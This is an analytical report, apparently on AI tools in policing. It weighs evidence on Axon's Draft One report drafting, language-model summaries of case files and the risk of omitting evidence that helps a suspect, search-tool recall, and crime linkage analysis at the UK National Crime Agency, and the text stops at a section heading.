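| Editing | The officer overlooks a mistake or makes a new one | A supervisor, if the mistake looks odd |
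| Approval | The supervisor, who wasn't there, passes it | A lawyer who watches the footage |
| Charge, bail and plea | Lawyers and judges rely on the written account | The defendant, who was there but may not be believed |

After the officer signs a report, the next people to read it usually have no memory of the incident to check it against. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident. It influences whether a judge finds probable cause, whether the defendant waits for trial in jail, and what plea bargain is reached. In a plea bargain, the defendant admits guilt, usually in return for a lighter charge or sentence. No trial follows, so the report may never be compared with the footage.

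### The Manchester trial

When Axon launched Draft One, it quoted an officer from a force that had tried the tool, who said users spent 82% less time writing reports.

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested the claim with the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. They preregistered the trial, recording their hypothesis and method of analysis before collecting data. They then randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. For each of the 755 reports the officers wrote, the researchers measured the time between opening it in the department's records system and sending it for review.

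Some officers write faster than others, so the main analysis gives each officer an average of their own:

**officer's average time = γ₀ + γ₁ × (1 with Draft One, 0 without) + individual variation**

γ₀ is the average time without the tool, and γ₁ is how many minutes the tool adds or saves. The researchers estimated γ₁ in five ways. The ranges below, calculated from their published standard errors, cover the effects the data can't rule out at the 95% level.

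| Reports analysed | Time without Draft One | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 minutes |
| All 755, on a logarithmic scale | 43 minutes | −2% | −20% to +20% |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 minutes | +3 minutes | −4 to +10 minutes |
| Under four hours | 51 minutes | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 minutes |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 minutes |

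None of the effects is statistically significant, and Adams and colleagues conclude that forces should expect no time savings. But the preregistered analysis, in the first row, is close to useless by itself, because its range includes even a saving of 82% (91 minutes out of 111). The range is so wide because a few reports took extraordinarily long, perhaps because officers opened them and then went to other calls. The researchers planned the trial assuming a standard deviation of 47 minutes, but the actual figure was 519, so the trial had far less statistical power than planned.

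The logarithmic analysis is the best of the five. It keeps every report but gives the extreme ones less influence, and it rules out any saving much larger than 20%. The last three rows can hide an effect, even though they look more precise, because they drop reports according to how long they took. For example, if Draft One cut a report from 70 minutes to 50, that report would join the under-one-hour group and raise the group's average.

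The same paper also analyses a full year of the officers' reports (6,084), comparing how the two groups' times changed after one group got Draft One. It again finds no significant effect. The 82% claim is therefore almost certainly wrong for the whole job of completing a report, but Draft One could still save about five minutes on a typical report.

Saving five minutes might not be worth the price of Draft One. Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the trial, says in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* that the quote for Draft One alone came to about 11% of what the Manchester department had left after paying its staff. The department didn't buy it. Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using Draft One in 2024 and said the reason was that it didn't save time, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*.

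### Why officers report savings that the trial didn't find

Many officers disagree with the trial's findings. One in Fort Collins, Colorado, told Duffy and Williams that a report now took ten minutes instead of 45. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the Manchester officers after the trial, and 48% of those who had used Draft One said it saved them time.

One explanation is that the officers and the researchers were timing different things. Draft One writes only the narrative. An officer must also make a separate entry for each victim, witness, suspect and piece of property or evidence. Suppose a report takes 50 minutes, including 20 for the narrative, and Draft One cuts the typing to five minutes but adds eight minutes of checking. The officer can truthfully say that typing the narrative takes 75% less time, but the whole report takes only 14% less,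 a saving too small for the Manchester trial to detect reliably.

Checking takes longer when the draft is poor. According to Techdirt, Lieutenant Matthew Barter of the Manchester police, a co-author of the trial, told Forbes that it was easier for officers to type the report themselves. They were spending their time deleting irrelevant material, fixing inaccuracies and adding facts the draft had missed.

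Officers' hopes for Draft One probably also affect how much time they think it saves. In the survey, officers who had used it and officers who hadn't did not differ significantly in how much they thought it sped up reports. If non-users expect about the same benefit as users report, the users' answers may reflect expectations more than experience. Adams attributes the users' answers to confirmation bias and says the data show that these officers were wrong. That goes a little too far, because the trial estimated an average, and an average of zero could include some officers who gained time and others who lost it.

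News coverage can also credit time savings to the wrong product. Techdirt's account of Draft One includes a police sergeant in Heber City, Utah, who says AI saves him six to eight hours a week. According to Sims, in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer*, the sergeant was referring to Code Four, another company's tool that analyses video as well as sound.

If data entry takes up most of the time, automating it is the obvious next step. Axon has built a second product, Form One, to fill in fields such as names and addresses. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, tried it for seven months, and officers complained about wrong names and number plates in emails that Forbes obtained. One wrote that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product. Complaints from individual officers are weaker evidence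 than a trial, but these fit the same pattern, in which the time spent correcting the software cancels out the time it saves.

### Better prose and doubtful accuracy

A tool that saves no time could still be useful if it improved reports. Axon's *Study Overview* describes a test in which 24 outside experts in policing, criminal law, and equity and inclusion scored reports from 1 to 5. Officers had written 59 of the reports alone and produced another 59 by editing a Draft One narrative, and the experts didn't know which were which.

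| Quality | Officer alone | Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Axon calls the last two differences statistically significant, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.019. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none. Testing five qualities gives five chances of a fluke, and under the strictest standard correction neither result would be significant. It is still quite plausible that a language model writes more fluently than a tired officer. A more serious problem is that none of the five scores measures accuracy. The experts scored the narratives without knowing what had happened, so even their "completeness" scores have limited meaning. Axon nevertheless concludes that its calibration keeps the narratives "factual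 and reliable", which the study didn't measure.

The officers in Axon's sample weren't randomly assigned to use Draft One, so the two groups of reports may also have come from different kinds of officers. Adams and his co-workers avoided this problem in a later study by using 80 reports from the randomised trial. Twenty of these were AI-assisted, according to the ACLU. The 92 reviewers, all sergeants or above, had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports, and they made 354 assessments.

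The raters did no better than chance at telling which reports involved AI. They found no difference in overall quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. Adams estimates the drop at roughly 14 percentile points, from the 50th to the 36th. In a computer analysis of the text, the AI-assisted reports used more complex language and were harder to read.

The accuracy result has a p-value of 0.038, but it is one of six ratings. If the six were independent and AI affected none of them, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would look significant. All six leaned against AI, which Adams also treats as significant. But reviewers scored the six qualities together, so a reviewer who disliked a report probably marked it down on several. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to reviewers, rather than counting its errors against the footage.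 The evidence that Draft One made reports less accurate is therefore fairly weak, and there is no sign that it made them better.

The most important result for review is that supervisors approved about 22% of reports at first reading, with or without AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete, but didn't send back more of them. The lower completeness ratings make sense for a system that works only from a transcript. The ACLU takes the lower accuracy ratings as a sign that AI prose doesn't fool experienced managers, and it may be right.

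People may also judge a tool's work differently when they know it is in use. In the survey by Boehme and colleagues, Manchester's supervisors thought reports had become noticeably better and more complete.

### A frog and a threat

The most famous error in an AI-drafted police report comes from Heber City, where Draft One wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Sims explains that *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and the software treated the film's dialogue as part of the incident. The officer noticed the error before submitting the report.

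*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test of Draft One on a past case, which ABC News in Australia reported in October 2026. The draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the footage she said there were no threats. The officer running the test caught the mistake.

Any reader would notice the error about the frog, but only someone who knows what the woman said would notice the error about the threat. The sentence looks plausible because many reports about a hidden gun mention earlier threats. A supervisor would have no reason to question it, and a prosecutor or judge might well treat the accused person as more dangerous because of it.

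The Australian officer was testing the software and had the footage available. An officer finishing several reports at the end of a shift has less reason to be suspicious of a draft and may remember only the gist of a conversation. The officer could check the draft against the recording, but watching half an hour of footage at normal speed would use up any time the software was likely to save.

According to Criminal Legal News, prosecutors in King County, Washington, found that Draft One had made another plausible-sounding error by placing an officer at a crime scene where the officer had not been. Their office stopped accepting AI-assisted narratives.

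The rate at which officers over-defer to drafted reports (*o* in the formula for team accuracy) must differ greatly between kinds of error. Suppose a force's drafts contain 20 absurd errors and 80 plausible ones, and officers catch 19 of the absurd errors but only 40 of the plausible ones. They have caught 59% of the errors, and 40 of the 41 that remain are plausible. Stories about errors that officers caught, like the one about the frog, therefore give a misleading picture of the errors that reach court.

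A better language model would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but officers who almost never find an error may stop looking for them.

### Errors planted on purpose

Axon puts deliberate mistakes into the drafts to try to keep officers reading them. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes a demonstration by police in Warren, where the draft contained a sentence clearing the main suspect because of a convincing alibi "involving a time loop". Officers have to find and delete such sentences. Phoenix, Arizona, is testing Draft One until 31 December 2026. The city councillor who pressed for the pilot says every draft there contains a planted error. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* quotes her as saying that this stops officers from simply ticking a box.

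Forces can also set a minimum amount of text that the officer must write, which in Warren is 10% of the narrative. EFF found in public records that Axon had told one police department about a bug that let officers bypass these controls at least three times.

Catching a planted absurdity shows that an officer looked at the text, but not that they compared it with what happened. An officer can spot a time loop while skimming, just as anyone would spot the frog, and may then feel that the checking is done. In the invented force above, officers catch 95% of absurd errors but only 50% of plausible ones. If the force logged only how often officers found the time loops, it would think its review was nearly perfect.

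No published trial appears to have tested whether planted errors help officers find real ones. The Phoenix pilot won't show this either, because its published measures include overtime, response times, arrests and time spent writing, but not the errors left in finished reports.

The closest evidence is *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception of a police incident* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, which contained false information for some of them, and then took memory tests. The false information made people's memories of the incident worse and changed how they perceived it. The researchers found that asking people to look actively for errors and showing them body-camera footage were both largely effective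 safeguards. The same team describes the protection as partial in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026).

So looking for errors can help. But these participants were looking for errors of any kind, while an officer looking for one silly sentence has an easier task and can stop after finding it. The participants had also only read about the incident, so the size of the effect may be different for officers who were there.

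A more informative safeguard would plant realistic errors, such as a changed time or a missing "not". The share that officers missed would directly estimate *o* for the errors that matter. But a missed error might end up in a sworn report and help send someone to prison, a risk that an absurd error such as a time loop doesn't carry. To prevent this, the software could record each planted error and block submission until the officer had removed it. A force could also avoid the risk by running the exercise on closed cases, as the Australian police did.

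### When the draft changes the officer's memory

Reviewing an AI draft depends on the officer remembering what happened, and the ACLU worries that reading the draft could alter that memory. Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports* explains that the group therefore wants officers to record their own recollections before they see the draft. Spearing and colleagues' results support the basic concern, since an inaccurate report damaged people's memory of an incident they had learned about only a day earlier.

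This would do more harm than an ordinary mistake. Suppose the officer who took the woman's statement had received the Australian draft, read it, thought it sounded right and signed it. A year later, the officer rereads the report before giving evidence and sincerely remembers hearing about threats. The officer's testimony now matches the written report, but both rely on the same faulty draft, and the defence would need the recording to show that.

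Adams also thinks that officers will remember less of an incident if they review an account of it than if they write one, even when the AI's draft is perfect. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief who appears on the same podcast, fears that an officer under cross-examination in a murder trial could say that the AI wrote the report and he only signed it.

Neither man wants officers to give up the tools. Adams suggests that the officer start with notes, an outline or a dictated account, let the model turn it into readable prose, and then edit every sentence. That would preserve the officer's independent memory and add what the officer saw to what the microphone recorded. It would also take longer than pressing a button, so a force that adopted it should expect to save even less time.

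Reports written without AI have weaknesses too. Jotwell's review of Ferguson's article notes that officers already reuse boilerplate text and change little more than the names and dates. An officer who pastes in a paragraph from an earlier drink-driving report isn't recalling much either, while an AI draft is at least based on a recording of the incident being reported.

### Keeping or discarding the first draft

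In most forces that use Draft One, nobody can later find out which sentences the software wrote. The officer copies the edited text into the force's records system, and the draft disappears when they close the window. EFF found that the remaining logs show when an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer changed. Some forces can't list which reports were drafted with the software. Police in Lafayette told EFF they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because its reports include a sentence disclosing the use of Draft One.

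Axon chose this design deliberately. At a public discussion, its product manager said the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police forces and prosecutors. US prosecutors must give the defence certain evidence, and a saved draft could become part of it. *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* reports that Axon also told Ars Technica that Draft One follows the long-standing police practice of keeping only the final, approved report. Another Axon manager compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a document.

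This argument has some merit. If forces kept every draft, defence lawyers could question officers about each deleted sentence, including many harmless corrections. The officer also takes responsibility for the final text.

EFF replies that a word processor holds one person's thoughts, while a Draft One report combines the work of Axon and the officer. The comparison also fails in practice because officers can usually explain why they wrote a sentence they later deleted. Nobody can question the language model that way, and running the recording through it again may produce a different draft. If a report contains a false statement, the saved draft may be the only way to tell whether the software made a mistake or the officer lied.

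Forces need the drafts too, to measure the quantities in the formula for team accuracy. By comparing each draft with the final report and a sample of recordings, a force could count how many errors the software made, how many the officer corrected, and how often the officer changed something that had been right. A force that discards its drafts can still count the errors in its final reports, but it can't tell how many errors its officers corrected.

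A recent case suggests that missing records can cause disclosure problems. On 29 October 2026, an Arizona state trooper arrested a man for drink-driving after seeing his car travelling at over 100 miles an hour. The trooper reported bloodshot eyes, a smell of alcohol and open containers in the car. The statement ended with a notice that Truleo's AI had helped to generate it from the officer's account. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, court commissioner Daniel Fenzel released the man because Fenzel could not determine whether there was probable cause. He noted that the trooper's original account was not included, so he couldn't tell how much of the narrative the AI had written.

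Pereira and Watts explain in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect* that the state police require troopers to check every draft against the footage and a supervisor to review the report. Those checks may have worked in this case, but the commissioner couldn't tell from the papers in front of him. The suspect's release didn't end the prosecution, and the court scheduled an arraignment for the following month.

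## Language models that summarise case files and evidence

A detective who opens an AI summary of 300 witness statements usually hasn't read the statements and wants the summary in order to avoid reading them, whereas an officer who signs an AI-drafted report has at least seen the incident.

Language models now transcribe interviews, translate messages, search seized phones and footage, and summarise statements or whole case files. Some also look for contradictions between documents, or list the "points to prove" that a witness's statement doesn't cover. Points to prove are the facts that the prosecution must establish for a particular offence.

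Police in Bedfordshire used a system called Nectar, from the American company Palantir, on 24 phones seized from a gang that had stolen about £800,000 from cash machines. According to tportal's *Razlog za zabrinutost?*, a Croatian account of a Guardian report, Nectar translated more than 100,000 Romanian messages in a day, charted the links between suspects and flagged about 120 possible further offences. The police say they use such output only to guide investigations, not as direct evidence in court. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* reports that a detective in Oklahoma City used a tool called Longeye to translate ten of a suspect's phone calls and found a confession. An interpreter can confirm a confession by listening to the call, but it is much harder to confirm that the other calls contained nothing important.

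### From a summary to a sentence

*Responsible AI in criminal justice*, published in March 2026, comes from PROBabLE Futures, a research project led by Northumbria University. It lists 15 police tasks that language models could do in England and Wales, 17 risks of using them, and 42 examples of how those risks could affect a case. The risks concern a tool's inputs and outputs, how people evaluate it, and how developers build and maintain it. Any of them could push a weak case forward or stop a strong one. Most of the examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often these problems occur.

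In a real trial, a Hertfordshire Constabulary tool called ADA wrote in a witness statement that "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described the woman in the interview.

An invented example shows how such an error could reach a prosecutor. A witness to a fight outside a pub tells police that a man called Dean punched another man. In the model's draft of her statement, Dean hits the man with a bottle. She and the officer overlook the mistake, she signs the statement, and a second model copies the false detail into the police report that summarises the case for the prosecutor.

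In more serious cases, the Crown Prosecution Service decides whether to charge. Its prosecutor asks whether there is enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and then whether prosecution is in the public interest. The bottle makes the offence look worse, so Dean may face a more serious charge. His solicitor reads the same evidence and may advise him to plead guilty.

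If Dean pleads guilty, there is no trial, and the prosecution can rely on the summary to describe the offence to the sentencing judge. He could get a longer sentence because of a bottle that never existed, and the error could later affect his prison category or parole. He can admit the punch and still dispute the bottle, but he would be contradicting a signed statement. Guilty pleas end 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court.

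If Dean goes to trial instead, the witness will say there was no bottle. The defence barrister will ask why her statement says there was, and the jury may stop believing her about the punch as well. The same mistake could get Dean too harsh a sentence or an undeserved acquittal. Correcting it before she signs the statement doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the police should still list the faulty draft among their unused material, and the defence could use it to suggest that she changed her account.

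The example involves two models, and longer chains lose more information. Suppose software transcribes a call, translates it, searches the translation and summarises the results. If each step independently preserves 95% of the relevant facts, only about 81% survive all four. *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (Police Professional, 2026), which covers the project's later survey of 70 tools, adds that chaining increases the danger from rare errors that people no longer check for.

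### Invented facts and missing ones

Anyone who compares Dean's case summary with the recording of the interview can discover that the sentence about the bottle is false, because nothing in the recording supports it.

Now suppose the model gets the punch right but leaves out the witness's next remark, that the other man had Dean by the throat. Like the legal answer that left out the necessity test, the summary contains nothing false. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information leaves nothing in the output to inspect. To find the omission, the officer would have to start from the recording and check whether each fact in it appears in the summary.

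Omissions are also common. Lin (2026) notes in *OmitEHR* that missing clinical information is now the most frequent failure found in evaluations of AI summaries of medical records.

Asking a second model to check the first may not solve this. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers planted errors in answer keys for a vocabulary task and asked language models to repair them. The models caught 71–86% of the wrong additions but only 10–15% of the omissions. Word lists are very different from witness statements, and the reviewing models had no extra information. When reviewers were given more help, the size of the gap changed, but they still caught a larger share of the wrong additions than of the omissions.

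The evidence on people is more mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors caught a quarter to a third of planted omissions and about the same share of planted factual errors. It also cites a study in which clinicians found 50.4% of omissions with the source document beside them. So people may be no worse at spotting omissions than other errors, but they miss many of both. Police forces shouldn't assume an officer will notice what is missing just because the original file is available.

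Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, try to make omissions visible. A deposition is a transcript of sworn testimony taken before a trial, and can run to hundreds of pages. Their prototype extracts a list of facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers, and marks each one as present, partly present or missing in the summary. A lawyer can then go straight to the missing facts. But a language model also makes the list, so any fact it leaves out won't be marked as missing. They demonstrate the prototype on nine civil transcripts but don't test how many omissions lawyers catch with it.

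Lin's detector flags important sentences that an AI summary leaves out. It learns which sentences are important from summaries that clinicians wrote. A police version would learn from officers' summaries. If officers had tended to leave out remarks that helped suspects, the detector would learn to treat such remarks as unimportant.

### When only the police ask the questions

The remark about Dean's throat is exculpatory (it tends to clear him) because it suggests self-defence. Leaving out a remark like this is more dangerous than leaving out one that incriminates him, partly because the police are less likely to notice. The case against Dean still looks complete without the remark about his throat, whereas if the summary left out the punch, an officer would see an obvious gap and go looking for the evidence.

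Most of the 15 tasks in *Responsible AI in criminal justice* are ones an investigator building a case would want done. One is to find passages in different statements that corroborate each other, and another is to list which of the points to prove are missing from a statement. None of the tasks is to list evidence that contradicts the allegation or points to someone else. An official said Nectar flags talk of drugs, cash machines or weapons. A text message showing that a suspect was at work at the time of the offence might mention none of these, so Nectar might not flag it.

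The suspect and the defence lawyer can't make up for this by instructing the tool themselves, because the police have the phone and the defence may not know what officers searched for. Officers in England and Wales must pursue reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from a suspect, but they can't follow up a message they don't know about.

The same software can also be used to look for evidence in a suspect's favour. Before one murder trial, the Metropolitan Police used AI to analyse CCTV footage to discount other possible suspects, according to LJMU's *Forensic science proves case in murder trial*. Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026) describes Closure, a tool for detectives that can suggest alternative theories and suspects, and JusticeText, which helps defence lawyers search body-camera footage. These examples show that such searches are possible,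 but don't establish that they reliably find evidence that would clear someone. A force could at least run every important search twice, once for evidence against the suspect and once for evidence in the suspect's favour, and record both.

Officers left things out of summaries long before AI, so it would be unfair to compare these tools with an officer who reads everything. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* also points out that when a manual search of video would take weeks, finding some of the relevant frames may be better than finding none. For instance, a search tool may find an alibi that nobody would otherwise have found. This argument holds only if officers treat the result as a partial search and don't write in the file that they have reviewed the footage.

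### The South Yorkshire prototype

South Yorkshire Police worked with the software company Fuzzy Labs, Microsoft and Sheffield Hallam University on an assistant for preparing case files. It can summarise a case, identify the people in it and their roles, build a timeline, compare the evidence with the points to prove, and flag inconsistencies between interviews and other documents. It also helps officers improve their own statements. A third of the force's frontline officers were relatively new at the time, and pairing each with an experienced colleague wasn't practical.

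The project is best known for the claim that the assistant could halve the time officers spend preparing files. The summary from the Police STAR Fund, which paid for the project, presents this as an estimate that depends on further development. The published accounts don't give timings, the number of cases tested, an error rate or a count of omissions. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *2024/2025 Police STAR Fund* lists less preparation time and better files among the results, but also lists confirming the productivity gains in operational use as a next step. It puts the prototype at technology readiness level 4, which on the usual nine-level scale means it works in a laboratory. Derbyshire Constabulary has since taken part in a further trial.

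The project therefore showed that a language model can produce these outputs from real police records inside a force's own computer system, but not that officers can rely on them. According to Fuzzy Labs' *Building an AI Assistant to Halve Police Case File Prep Time*, only the software around the model was open-source. The model itself was OpenAI's 4.1 Nano, a commercial product, although the summary describes the tools as open-source and free of licences. Forces can replace the model, but they would then need to test the assistant's accuracy again.

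The assistant's log is worth copying. It records what officers asked, what the assistant answered and which version of the model it used. With access to such a log, Dean's lawyer might find that nobody had asked about self-defence.

The evidence on Hertfordshire's ADA is better, because independent researchers evaluated it. ADA turned the audio of video calls with domestic abuse victims into draft witness statements within about three minutes. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, found small errors and omissions in the drafts, and words that witnesses would not normally use. ADA helped officers who struggled to write statements, but experienced officers wrote better ones themselves, and extra checking reduced the time saved. These findings apply to the first version, which Hertfordshire had revised before the evaluation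 appeared.

ADA also had a safeguard that a case summary lacks. The witness had to agree to the statement before signing it, so she could notice if it left out something she had said.

### 800 hours of footage in three hours

The best-known claim about speed comes from the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, which announced the launch of a national centre for police AI in June 2026. According to the announcement, AI reviewed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in three hours during an early trial, "producing an early guilty plea".

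That is about 267 times faster than watching the footage at normal speed, which would take one person 20 weeks at 40 hours a week. Even if officers then spent a week checking the software's findings, the saving would be very large. There is no good reason to doubt that software can work this fast.

But the announcement omits how long people spent checking the results and how much relevant footage the software missed. The guilty plea suggests that the software found something persuasive, though it may have missed other important footage, and a plea makes it less likely that anyone will go back and look. The government also chose this case as a success story, so we can't infer from it how the tool performs in a typical investigation.

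The announcement's other example is half a million e-books of data "translated instantly", leading to the arrest of a gang. This appears to be the Bedfordshire case. In tportal's account, half a million e-books was the size of everything on the phones, including photographs and location records, while the translation covered more than 100,000 messages and took a day. Tportal credits the arrests to human work. The tool still saved a great deal of time, but the announcement makes it sound as if the software did the whole investigation.

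In 2024 The Independent reported that a tool called Söze had reviewed the evidence in 27 complex cases in 30 hours, work that would have taken a person an estimated 81 years. These figures measure how fast the tool worked, but not how much of the important evidence it found.

### Two missing documents among 10,000

Suppose police seize 10,000 documents, 40 of them relevant, and a search tool flags 400, including 95% of the relevant ones.

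| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38 | 362 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,598 | 9,600 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

Officers read all 400 flagged documents and correctly pick out the 38 that matter, so they know that 9.5% of the flagged documents were relevant. But they can't work out that the tool found 95% of the relevant documents, because they don't know how many relevant documents there are in total. The 400 documents would look the same if the tool had missed none, two or 50. A second officer who reads the same 400 will learn nothing more about what is missing.

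The officers could read a random sample of the unflagged documents, but a sample of 500 would have only about a 10% chance of including either of the missing two. They would need to read about 2,800 for an even chance. Finding nothing in a sample of 500 would also be weak evidence that the tool had missed few relevant documents. Even if it had missed 55 and found only 38 out of 93 (41%), about one such sample in 20 would contain none of the missed documents.

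Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The tool sorts 9,636 of the 10,000 documents correctly, or 96.4%, but a program that flagged nothing would score 99.6%.

Even a tool that really does find 95% of the relevant documents can miss most of those that help the suspect. Suppose that 37 of the 40 relevant documents incriminate him and three help him. A tool that finds all 37 but only one of the three has still found 38 of the 40, or 95%. Evaluators should therefore report separately the share of incriminating documents found and the share of exculpatory documents found. They should also draw the exculpatory documents from several cases, since three are too few to give a reliable figure.

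### Testing for missed evidence

Finding out what a tool misses requires searching the same material another way. The West Midlands police and crime commissioner published a trial protocol for facial recognition software that searches CCTV footage (West Midlands PCC, 2020). The trial is designed to compare reviewers who use the software with reviewers who went through the same footage by hand in a live investigation. It examines whether they reach the same conclusions, how long each method takes and what kinds of footage cause problems.

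People miss things too, so a good test would allow for relevant clips that the manual review missed. Suppose that manual reviewers find 30 relevant clips and the software finds 36, with 27 clips on both lists. The software found 27 of the reviewers' 30, or 90%. If its 36 clips are also 90% of all the relevant clips, there are 40 in total. The two lists together contain 39 different clips, so both methods probably missed one. This estimate assumes that the two methods miss clips independently. If both fail on dark or blurred footage, more clips are missing than estimated, and the software found less than 90% of the total.

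The College of Policing's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* sets out a study of video tools in three forces, due to finish in April 2026. The study covers costs, time savings and effects on investigations, but the plan doesn't mention counting missed evidence. The study also aims to develop standard measures for later evaluations, which should include the amount of evidence missed.

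There isn't much time to add it. PoliceAI plans for up to ten forces to pilot tools during 2026–27 that help officers triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence, and it intends to extend them to every force in 2027. The government has promised independent tests of accuracy and bias. If those tests cover only what the tools flag, they will have the same flaw as checking only the 400 documents.

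### Advice for forces that want to evaluate a tool

PROBabLE Futures published its own advice in May 2026, in the brief by Ogbonna and colleagues. Workshop participants had tried using language models to translate a suspect's audio file, transcribe an interview with a vulnerable victim, summarise body-camera video and brief an officer taking over a case. The brief makes 20 recommendations. Forces should decide what counts as good enough before deploying a tool, test it on real police data where the law allows, and start with less sensitive crimes such as shoplifting before moving on to sexual offences. They should look most closely at the errors that could do most harm, and keep testing after deployment.

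Participants also preferred time-stamped bullet points to polished prose for video summaries written by a model, because readers tend to infer things from a story. "The suspect walked in the room at 5:03pm" is easier to check than a sentence saying that he walked in suspiciously. The preference is sensible, but bullet points can leave out a crucial minute of the video as easily as a paragraph can.

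The brief is right that time savings may be a bad sign, since officers who accept everything work fastest. A lack of time savings may mean that officers are thinking carefully, as the brief suggests, or that the tool is bad. Evaluators can't tell which without counting the errors in the finished work, including omissions.

That count requires somebody who knows what would help a suspect. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that the evaluators include prosecutors and other lawyers, independent experts, and people from affected communities. Defence lawyers would be especially useful because they routinely look for what the police summary left out.

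## Crime linkage analysts at the UK National Crime Agency

Officers who use an AI summary to avoid reading a case file have little chance of noticing what it leaves out. Analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the country's work against organised crime, tried an AI tool under much better conditions. They were specialists, usually had more than an hour for each case, and could look up other records about any crime the tool suggested.

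The tool helps with crime linkage, which means working out whether the same person committed two or more crimes. DNA can settle the question, but many offenders leave none, so analysts also compare what the offender did, where and when.

### Searching 37,000 offences for one offender

The NCA's Serious Crime Analysis Section does crime linkage work for police forces across the UK. According to the National Crime Agency's *Serious Crime Analysis Section*, the unit grew out of a review of the Yorkshire Ripper investigation, which highlighted the need for a national record of serious sexual offences. Forces send in case files, and staff called crime indexers code the details into a database, which now covers around 37,000 stranger sexual offences.

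An analyst starts with one crime, the index offence, and lists behaviours that the offender might repeat. They then search for other crimes with the same behaviours and compare the details. The National Crime Agency's *Crime Analyst* explains that the investigating officer receives a report justifying each suggested link. The officer can treat the link as an investigative lead, but still has to find out who committed the crimes.

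The method assumes that offenders are consistent, behaving similarly from one crime to the next, and distinctive, behaving differently from other offenders. A man who always attacks at night is consistent, but so many other offenders also attack at night that an analyst can infer very little from the similarity.

*Linking serial sexual offences* (2019) tested both assumptions on 3,364 sexual crimes from five countries. Its measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random pair of crimes by one offender scores as more alike than a random pair by different offenders. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The AUC was 0.86 at best, 0.85 when the data included one-off offences and unsolved series, and 0.79 when the researchers used only unsolved series that DNA had linked. The 0.79 figure is probably the best guide for an analyst with an unsolved crime,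 because police may have solved some of the other series partly by noticing that the crimes were alike.

*Understanding the Geography of Rape through the Integration of Data* gives an example of links between crimes that police could miss if they relied on behaviour alone. DNA from rape kits helped to identify an American offender with 22 known rapes. The study concludes that without the DNA, police would probably not have linked his attacks in Akron, on campuses and in victims' homes. He was unusually prolific, so his case doesn't show how often police would miss such links.

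### Why analysts need a ranking

Even a model with a good AUC can suggest far too many links to check. *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network* (Zhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on the NCA's database. It does the same job as the model the analysts used, though it may not be the same one. The best version had an AUC of 0.84 on crimes from the training period, compared with 0.75 for logistic regression, the standard statistical method.

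The researchers then tested the model on 1,165 solved crimes from 2021 to 2025, after the training period. These crimes form 678,030 possible pairs, of which only 68 were true links. One version of the model found 53 of the 68. The version with the fewest false alarms found 29 and wrongly flagged 97,013 other pairs, more than 3,300 for each true link it found. If it flagged the same share of pairs in a search of 37,000 offences, it would flag about 5,300 crimes for every index offence.

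Ranking the results makes the work manageable because an analyst can start with the most likely links and stop when time runs out. The University of Leicester's *Tackling prolific offenders through crime linkage*, a policy brief by some of the tool's developers, reports that 95 of the algorithm's top 100 pairs were true links. That is impressive, but those were the easiest pairs to link. An analyst has to find links to one particular crime, which may not appear in any of those pairs. The figure also doesn't measure how many true links were ranked lower.

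Police generally prefer a false alarm to a missed link, according to work on romance fraud in *Statistical Crime Linkage* (Judd, Tansell and colleagues, 2025). That preference makes sense only if someone reliably rules out the false alarms.

### What LATIS shows an analyst

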